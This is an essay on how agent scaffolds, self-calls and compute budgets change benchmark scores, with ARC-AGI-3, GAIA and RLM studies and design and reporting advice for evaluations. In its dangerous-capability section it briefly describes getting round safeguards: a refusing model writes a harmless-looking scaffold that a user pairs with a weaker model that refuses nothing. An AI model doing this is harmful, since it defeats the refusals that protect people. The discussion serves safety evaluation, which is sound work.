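| Which product should a company buy? | *s*(*m*, *h*) and the cost, for each complete system on offer |
| How much could scores rise without a new model? | *s*(*m*, *h*) in the usual scaffold and in the best one known |
| Could the model help someone do serious harm? | The highest *s*(*m*, *h*) over every *h* that person could build or copy |

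### Comparing models in a shared scaffold

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the higher-scoring model is better, at least in that scaffold. If each ran in an agent tuned for it, the scores compare two agents, and the difference may not come from the models. They liken this to motor racing, where a lap time depends on the driver, the tyres and the strategy as well as the engine.

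They want evaluators to state in advance which parts belong to the system being tested. In a test of GPT-5, the system prompt, the child-call function and the answer parser are test equipment, so a rival model must be tested with the same ones. In a test of an RLM product, the developers may change all three. By this standard, the earlier comparison of OpenCode running GPT-5 with Claude Code running Opus 4.1 ranks products rather than models.

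One objection to a shared scaffold is that developers get no credit for building a better one. Zhu and colleagues address this with separate leaderboards for models and for agents. A harder problem, which they acknowledge, is that a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, used a deliberately simple scaffold that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

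The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol now beat Opus 5. In ARC Prize's own results, Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so the ranking depended on the settings. But the claim compared Sol's score in OpenAI's preferred set-up with Opus 5's score in ARC Prize's set-up, and the two scores came from different games.

ARC Prize now runs two tests and labels each result. In the Standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's features to preserve reasoning and compact long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%.

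TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, so its like-for-like lead is still large, but it is 55 points instead of 92.

In the Standard scaffold, Astra had to start each move from what an earlier call had passed on, as a child call does. Depending on the reasoning effort, it scored between 36 and about 80 points lower than with the adapter. In these games, each move builds on what the model learned from the previous ones, so starting fresh hurts performance.

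### ARC Prize's rules for scaffolds

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general API settings that every user can turn on, but not scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

It isn't always clear whether a scaffold is specific to a benchmark. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an unverified score of 36.1% for Opus 4.6 with the company's own agent framework, compared with 0.2% without it. In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a user called lairv relayed the developers' statement that the scaffold wasn't specific to the benchmark. Another user, fchollet, presumably Chollet, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to the prompts.

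The distinction matters because a scaffold tailored to one task can fail badly on others. In tests with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Developers can submit general-purpose agents to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported and come from the public games. ARC Prize verifies only a few exceptional entries. It requires their code to be public and reruns them on semi-private games, which it shows only to the model providers it tests. It accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other. Prime Agent wasn't on the community leaderboard in late November 2026.

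According to Agentpedia, the 95.5% score comes from the public games, and the linked scorecard is for a different run that scored 95.2%. ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones, so an easier test probably doesn't explain the 65-point gap between this score and Opus 5's verified one. But anyone can practise on the public games and adjust a scaffold until it works.

The 95.5% is also weak evidence about the effect of recursion. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with a general-purpose scaffold, and the community leaderboard lists an agent that scored 99.0% for $400 by writing and testing a Python model of each game. Memory and the ability to run code may be enough to reach such scores. To show that the self-calls contributed, Prime Intellect would have to run Prime Agent with them switched off and compare the scores.

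### How large are scaffold effects in controlled studies?

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with preregistered hypotheses. GAIA's questions require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The study used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each.

The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which one model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan and a fresh call to the same model carries it out. Planner-Actor-Rater also has the model review its progress. The last two scaffolds call the same model in separate roles, but the scaffold rather than the model determines when each call happens.

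The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A software bug crashed some of the Claude runs, so the Level 2 results appear both with the crashed runs counted as wrong and with them left out:

| Model | Level 1, crashes left out | Level 2, crashes counted as wrong | Level 2, crashes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
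| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The headline result is Opus 4.7's 28-point gain, from 56% with ReAct to 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. A bug crashed some runs when the model tried to fetch a web page and got a certain error. Those runs may have been harder than average, in which case leaving them out would inflate the scores of the scaffolds that crashed. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search function, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the loop.

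The smallest gaps may be noise. Even if three scaffolds are equally good, noise in their scores will create a gap between the best and the worst. If each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, that gap would average about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points are about that size.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap, possibly because it already scored 83% on the easier Level 1 questions with ReAct and had little left to gain there. Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 only for the Claude models, so a scaffold that helps one company's models may do little for another's. Starace also turned off reasoning mode for every model to save money, and a separate planning step might add less with it on.

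A buyer cares more about the price than the reasons. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate system at Level 2 (86.0%) and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater.

More parts can also make a scaffold worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common parts: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review. On questions that need facts from several articles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts, averaged over ten repetitions. On school mathematics, a combination of three parts scored 43% and all five scored 24%. Each run had at most four short steps, so planning and reviewing may have used up steps needed to solve the problem.

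In every setting that Liu tested, some smaller combination did at least as well as the full set. Noise alone could produce this result, because the best of many noisy scores will usually beat any single one. The best combination's lead over the full set was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, 19% for the 70B version and under 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 8B figure is better evidence than the other two because it alone comes from repeated runs, ten in all.

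This is compatible with the GAIA results, because extra instructions that a large model can use may confuse a small one. Similarly, the RLM scaffold lowered the older Qwen model's average and raised the newer one's.

### Did the model have the ability all along?

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* that today's AI models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. On this view, models can often do every part of a task that they fail as a whole, but they lack good management. Two of the three also developed the RLM, a tool for this kind of management.

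Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, tested the idea on LongCoT-mini. The benchmark's developers had concluded that RLMs struggle when the parts of a problem depend on each other in complicated ways. Zhang and Khattab replied that code can represent such dependencies, and looked at GPT-5.2's failed runs. In most of them, the root had tried to solve a sub-problem by brute force and crashed the REPL. The root also rarely checked its children's answers. The hints that added 15 points to the RLM's score warn against these mistakes.

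So the claim that an RLM can't solve these problems was wrong. But Claude Code, an agent from a different company, wrote the hints overnight after reading the failed runs on the same benchmark. If managing a task is part of the ability to do it, GPT-5.2 lacked part of the ability to solve these problems.

A higher score can also come from skill at writing a program that solves the problem. That is a real ability, but LongCoT was designed to test long chains of reasoning. Even without hints, the RLM raised GPT-5.2's score from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% in logic, two subjects where a program can search for the answer. Its computer science score fell from 40.4% to 11.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run as an RLM, showed the same pattern, scoring 96.2% in logic and 4.0% in computer science.

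OpenAI's result with GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence for hidden ability, because a gain shows more about the model when the scaffold contains less information about the task. The score almost tripled when OpenAI kept the model's own reasoning and summarised its history, although neither change gave the model tools, a plan or information about the games.

There are some signs that scaffolded scores today predict what later models will do unaided. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that agents based partly on the RLM scored 85.3% with Opus 4.6 on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of grid puzzles. The same approach added 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Opus 4.5. Five months later, Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private tasks with no agent scaffold or tools. On ARC-AGI-3, Symbolica scored 36.1% in March, four months before Opus 5 scored 30.2%.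 A forecast based only on Opus 4.6's 0.2% there would have been far too low. However, these are only two cases, and the tasks weren't identical.

### When "itself" includes other models

GPT-5-mini handled the child calls in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, so GPT-5's 56.0% on OOLONG measures both how well GPT-5 organised the work and how well GPT-5-mini labelled the questions. The score probably understates GPT-5's capability, since GPT-5 children would presumably label at least as well, but it overstates GPT-5-mini's, because a stronger model wrote the instructions. Swapping the two models' roles could produce a very different score.

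A stronger model can also write the whole scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave various "builder" models 195 labelled examples and had them write scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. On four benchmarks about working out what people believe or want, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 by itself and 0.763 over 57 runs with these scaffolds. The best run reached 0.912, compared with 0.619 for the larger GPT-5.4 by itself.

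Much of the gain came from replacing the model's reasoning with ordinary code. On BigToM, for example, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change. Builders turned this into fixed rules, so a perfect score from a scaffold that uses them shows almost nothing about GPT-5.4-mini.

Qian and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini build scaffolds for itself, which makes it possible to compare self-management with help from a stronger model:

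| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | Scaffold by GPT-5.4-mini | Scaffold by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.503 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.569 | 0.649 | 0.803 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.412 | 0.619 | 0.842 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.469 | 0.474 | 0.857 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.681 | 0.875 |

By itself, GPT-5.4-mini gained half as much on average as it did with GPT-5.5's help, and most of that gain came from BigToM. On MuMA-ToM, builders almost always left the reasoning to the target model, so GPT-5.4-mini presumably did most of the reasoning in the last column too. It seems to have had an ability that GPT-5.5 could bring out but that it couldn't bring out by itself. This is close to what the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis predicts, though the better manager was also a better model.

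One model can help another through text alone. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that gemini-3.7-flash scored 96.4% on the public games by learning from manuals that gpt-5.6 had written. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether a model can work out unfamiliar games. A model that has read a guide to those games has an easier task, even if it handles every call during the run.

### Judging danger by the best attainable score

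A malicious user doesn't have to accept the evaluator's scaffold. For a safety threshold, the relevant number is therefore the highest score that such a user could reach, and any scaffold the evaluator tries gives only a lower bound:

max *s*(*m*, *h*) over scaffolds tested ≤ max *s*(*m*, *h*) over scaffolds a user could build

A weak scaffold can thus give false reassurance, but it can't make a model look more capable than it is. Noise can do that when an evaluator tests several scaffolds and reports the best score. If ten scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best score will be almost 5 points too high on average. Running the best-scoring scaffold again on new questions corrects this.

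METR, which estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, calls its published numbers reasonable lower bounds, according to Starace. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the others. Extra effort on a few models makes sense if they are closest to a danger threshold, but it makes comparisons with the other models less fair. The same published score is often used both to judge how dangerous a model is and to compare it with others.

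Default settings can score well below the best ones. Starace's ReAct scaffold is the default for GAIA in the package that accompanies Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. An evaluator who used it unchanged would have reported 56% for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, while Planner-Actor-Rater reached 70% even with its crashed runs counted as failures. It doesn't matter here whether the loop or the tools made the difference, since a user can change both.

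The main difficulty with this approach is deciding where to stop. A user could attach a much stronger model to a weak one and have it do all the work, but the danger would come from the stronger model. A sensible limit is to count only what the tested model adds to what the user already has.

Scaffolds complicate this because they are easy to copy. Once GPT-5.5 has written a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini, anyone with the file can use it. A strong model with good safeguards might refuse a dangerous task but still write a harmless-looking scaffold, which a user could combine with a weaker model that refuses nothing. Better scaffolds can also appear after the evaluation, as Prime Agent did within two weeks of Opus 5's verified score, so a safety assessment based on the best scaffold available at the time can become outdated.

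How well a tuned score predicts real harm depends largely on whether the user can practise. Claude Code had GPT-5.2's failed runs to learn from, Qian and colleagues' builders had labelled examples, and the ARC-AGI-3 developers had the public games. Someone looking for a flaw in software they can download can also practise, by trying as often as they like. Opus 4.6's 0% on the unfamiliar game may be a better guide than a tuned score to the harm someone could do with a single attempt at an unfamiliar system.

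The relevant score also depends on who manages the model. Help from other people and models should count when the concern is a person misusing a model. For an AI agent acting without such help, the more relevant score is the one it can reach in a scaffold it makes itself, which for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.681, not 0.875.

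## How should an evaluation with self-calls be designed and reported?

A high score with self-calls doesn't show that the self-calls produced it, whether the evaluator wants to compare models or judge a danger. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model answers better when it can call itself, and has 200 questions with known answers about accident reports like the safety inspectorate's. Half of the reports are about 100,000 tokens long and fit in the model's 200,000-token context window, while the other half are about 800,000 tokens long and don't fit.

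### Five arms on the same tasks

The evaluator runs every question in five set-ups, or arms:

| Arm | How the model gets the report | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | All of it in the prompt | – | – |
| Compaction | In portions, with summaries replacing older text | Plain model | Summarising |
| REPL without child calls (depth 0) | As a variable | Plain model | Context offloading and running code, together |
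| Depth 1 | As a variable, with plain child calls | Depth 0 | Child calls |
| Depth 2 | As a variable, with children that have a REPL | Depth 1 | Children that can write code and delegate |

The most important comparison here is between depth 1 and depth 0, because comparing depth 1 with the plain model would attribute the REPL's effects to the child calls. The evaluator should also give separate results for short and long reports, because the plain model can't read the long ones.

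The arms should otherwise be as similar as possible, with the same limits on rounds and printed output. The children should run on the same model as the root, or the comparison will also depend on how good the child model is. The prompts for depth 0 and depth 1 can't be identical, since depth 0 has no child-call function to describe, but both can use the same sample code.

Adding one ingredient at a time has a weakness because an ingredient's effect can depend on which others are already present. In Liu's tests of scaffold parts, adding self-review to a small model with tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193. When the model also had step-by-step reasoning, adding self-review barely changed the score, which rose from 0.215 to 0.220.

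Child calls may help less when the input is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tested CodeAct, an agent that runs code but has the whole input in its prompt. With GPT-5 on the 50 OOLONG questions, CodeAct scored 38% with a search tool and 40% when child calls replaced the search tool. In the RLM, child calls added 20 points on the same questions, though the replication at Apple found a much smaller gain. To claim that child calls help in general, an evaluator would therefore need a sixth arm like CodeAct, with child calls and the input in the prompt.

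### A control with the same budget

A run at depth 1 can make dozens of model calls, while the plain model makes one. More calls would probably help even if the model used them in a much simpler way. For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority answer from five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real attempts tend to fail on the same questions, but a rise from 60% to 70% with self-calls could still be mostly due to the extra computing.

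The evaluation therefore needs a control that spends the same budget on independent attempts and returns the most common answer. The number of attempts is

*k* = average tokens in a whole self-calling run / average tokens in one attempt

If a depth-1 run on a short report uses 525,000 tokens and a plain call uses 105,000, the control should be five plain calls. On the long reports, every plain call would fail, so the evaluator should repeat the depth-0 run instead. At 75,000 tokens per run, the same token budget allows seven runs.

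The control has to choose its answer without seeing the answer key. Counting a question as solved when any of the five attempts is right would give the control help that a user wouldn't have. Voting works badly when the answer is a long list, because the attempts may all be different. In that case, the scaffold can return the attempt most similar to the others.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a useful rule for comparing systems whose budgets don't match exactly. A system can claim a gain only if it beats a control that used *at least* as much of the chosen resource. A gain is ruled out if a control that used *no more* of that resource did as well or better. For example, if depth 1 beats five attempts but used enough tokens for eight, the result is undecided.

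### What happens when budgets match

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. Anthropic doesn't describe an equal-budget control. Its single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

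That can be a benefit, because a single agent may be unable to make good use of four times as many tokens once its context window fills up. A safety evaluator who wants the highest score a user could reach should count the multi-agent result, whatever the source of the gain. But the 90.2% gain doesn't show that delegation is a better way to use tokens than the alternatives.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems, mostly systems in which several copies of a model discuss a question. Five studies compared the systems with both a single call and repeated independent attempts. Of 123 results in which the system beat a single call, 53 showed no gain over repeated attempts. In most of those 53, the gain over a single call was small enough to be noise. The nine studies aren't a random sample, and six were intended as sceptical audits.

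One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, shows the pattern. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single call scored 67.0% and a debate between five copies scored 71.5%. A plain vote on the answers that the five copies gave *before* debating scored 74.7%. The debate seemed to help only because it was compared with a single call.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five multi-agent designs under the same limits on reasoning tokens, using questions that required combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best multi-agent design 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal (42.6% and 42.3%). The multi-agent designs were ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

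These results don't transfer directly to an RLM. In most of the debates, every copy read the same short question, so the copies had no new information to give each other. An RLM's children read different parts of an input that may be too long for one call. Tran and Kiela found that a chain of agents clearly beat the single agent once they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones. This is much harsher than context rot, but the result suggests splitting up the work helps more when a model can't use its context well.

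However, splitting up information that one call could easily read can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of a small Llama model were each given only some of the clues to a four-choice question. After a debate, they answered correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single call given all the clues was correct 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

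### Counting the budget over the whole tree

The budget of a run has to include every call in the tree:

*B* = Σ (input tokens + output tokens), summed over the root's calls and all the children's calls

The logged token usage should include retries, failed calls, summaries written during compaction, and any extra call that formats the answer. Hidden reasoning counts as output. In the earlier example with 10,000 questions, the root read at most 9,000 tokens over three calls, while its 100 children read 215,000. A log of the root alone would have left out about 96% of the input.

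The evaluator should record four other quantities separately:

- The number of calls, because provider limits and the scaffold's own caps often apply to calls and not to tokens.
- Money, because a child model may be much cheaper than the root. Providers also tend to charge less for text they have recently processed, so the log should give both the tokens used and the tokens billed.
- Elapsed time, from the user's request to the final answer. When children run in parallel, this is much shorter than the calls' combined running time.
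- The use of outside tools, such as web searches, because a system that may search more often has an advantage that doesn't appear in its token count.

A control can rarely match all of these. If the children run on a cheap model, a control with the same number of tokens from the root model will cost more. The evaluator should choose the resource to match before seeing any results.

Systems with the same limit may use different amounts of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the single agents took 7.2 turns on average and the teams with a central coordinator took 27.7. In Tran and Kiela's error analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single agent and a chain of agents both had a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens. The single agent used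 about 260 and the chain about 530, though the counts for Gemini are approximate.

The scaffold also needs a rule for sharing a limit among children. Tran and Kiela divided the budget equally between the workers, which requires knowing the number of workers in advance, but an RLM's root decides during the run how many children to call. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* instead counts every component's usage against a shared pool from which amounts can be reserved. In an RLM, the scaffold could reserve a maximum for each child before it starts and return what the child doesn't use to the pool. It should also reserve enough for the root to write its answer, or a run could use its whole budget on collecting labels and end before the root can report them.

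### A token limit and a time limit can give opposite rankings

Child calls that run in parallel tend to use more tokens but take less time. Anthropic found that running sub-agents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The system used many more tokens than a chat.

The table uses invented figures to show how this can affect a ranking. Compaction reads a long report in order, which is slow but uses few tokens. Depth 1 sends pieces of the report to many children at once and sometimes checks their work with a second round of calls. An unfinished run counts as wrong.

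| Invented figures | Compaction | Depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers among finished runs | 60% | 70% |
| Runs that finish within 1 million tokens | 100% | 50% |
| Runs that finish within 5 minutes | 40% | 100% |
| Score with the token limit | 60% | 35% |
| Score with the time limit | 24% | 70% |

Both rankings are correct for their own limit. A company that pays by the token would prefer compaction, while someone who has to respond to a cyberattack within minutes would prefer depth 1. An evaluator who reports results under only one limit may mislead readers who face the other. Where money allows, a curve of scores at several limits is more informative than a single score. The evaluator should rerun the tasks at each limit instead of cutting old runs short, because a root that is told its limit can plan around it.

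### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the true success rates are 60% at depth 0 and 70% at depth 1. If each arm gets different tasks, the number needed per arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.7, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 tasks per arm.

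Giving both arms the same tasks saves a lot, because a task that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference. Let *q* be the share of tasks that exactly one arm gets right, and *d* the difference in success rates:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*²

If the arms disagree on 20% of tasks, about 149 tasks are enough. That is 298 runs instead of 706.

Tran and Kiela's error analysis shows how much pairing can reduce the number of questions needed. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent, 72 only as a chain of agents, 265 both ways, and 714 neither way. The single agent's lead is 52 questions, or 4.4 percentage points. With pairing, the margin of error is about 2.3 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give 3.7 points, and reducing that to 2.3 would take about two and a half times as many questions.

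With 20% disagreement, the evaluator's 200 questions would reliably detect a difference as small as about 9 points. With only the 100 long reports, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 12 points, and with a 50-question test like the one for OOLONG, it would be about 16. Smaller tests are still useful early in development. Anthropic started with about 20 questions, when a prompt change might raise success from 30% to 80%. By the first formula, detecting a jump that large takes only 12 tasks per arm.

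More comparisons require more tasks. If the evaluator tests four differences and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 20%. Testing each at 1.25% corrects for this but raises the number of tasks needed from 149 to about 212. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids this increase.

The same problem arises when a team tries many prompts or scaffolds and reports the best. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 arrangements, none of which was truly better than the control. Ignoring the search produced a false claim of a gain in 24.6% of cases, and a procedure that accounted for the search cut this to 2.0%. The evaluator should therefore choose prompts on separate tasks and report the resources the search used.

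Repeated attempts at the same question reduce noise but don't count as new questions. To estimate uncertainty, Starace repeatedly drew a random set of questions and kept all three attempts at each one. The scaffolds shared each draw, which preserved the benefit of pairing. If several questions concern the same accident report, the evaluator should draw whole reports instead of individual questions.

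### Expensive runs and unfinished runs

A few runaway runs can dominate the average cost, as they probably did for GPT-5 on OOLONG at depth 2. The mean cost there was about twice the mean at depth 3, a difference of $0.59 with a margin of error of about $0.91. A single very expensive run could account for most of that difference.

The median shows what a typical run costs, and the 95th percentile shows how expensive the worst runs get. The mean is also needed because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total cost. With 200 runs, only ten lie above the 95th percentile, so that figure is uncertain. A plot of all the costs takes little space and shows the full distribution.

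A run that hits a limit should normally count as wrong, since a user with the same limit would have no answer either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts calls as wrong when they reach the token cap or return an answer that the scaffold can't parse. Leaving such runs out usually inflates the score of the arm that fails most often. If depth 2 answers 120 of 200 questions correctly and hits a limit on 30 others, its score is 60%. Leaving out those 30, which were probably among the harder questions, would raise it to 71%.

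In a safety evaluation, an unfinished run doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator should report how many runs hit each limit and repeat some of them with a higher limit. If many then succeed, the original score mostly reflected the limit.

Failures outside the model need a different rule. Zhu and colleagues note that a provider's content filter can block a request before the model answers it, and that a simple scoring script will record this as a wrong answer. They recommend logging such events separately. Starace's script reran attempts that had crashed, but never ones that had produced a wrong answer. This rule is fair if the evaluator sets it in advance and applies it to every arm. Crashes caused by the model's own code should still count against the model.

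### What published evaluations leave out

Most published evaluations omit settings that readers need to interpret the scores. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in areas such as medicine, law and coding, using a language model to extract the details. The full text was available for 4,766 papers, and only 18.4% of these gave the date of the tests. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on, and among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had any. Only 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied to their model, rising to 3% for papers from 2026.

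The models also tend to be out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this index. Most papers don't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, and the size of the gap depends on this assumption. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

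About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader could easily mistake a result from an old model without tools for a finding about current systems. The audit can't show how many of these conclusions would change with a newer model or better settings.

Self-calls add settings that can go unreported. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the three most important items on their checklist would take about two sentences in a paper. The list below needs more space, but most of it can go in an appendix or a public folder. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends, evaluators should mark unmeasured values as missing instead of estimating them.

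| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The full seed text, including examples and function descriptions | A page of hints raised GPT-5.2's RLM score on LongCoT-mini by 15 points, so the score means little without the prompt. |
| The root and child models, with exact versions, reasoning settings and test dates | A weaker child model can lower the score, and a name such as "ChatGPT" has referred to many different models. |
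| The recursion depth allowed and the depth used | A model that never started a nested session can't have benefited from permission to do so. |
| What each child inherits and what survives between calls and test items | Shared histories and files can spread one copy's mistake to the others or leak answers between questions. |
| The transport, with all limits on time, calls, rounds and output | A slow connection and a strict time limit can stop children before they answer. |
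| Parsing failures and the rules for retries | A parser that couldn't handle Kimi K2's output at first made every one of its RLM runs fail. |
| The total budget over the call tree, with medians and high quantiles | Other researchers need it to build an equal-budget control. |
| Full logs of every call, with times and errors | Others can use them to recount the budget, rescore the answers and look for leaks without paying for new runs. |
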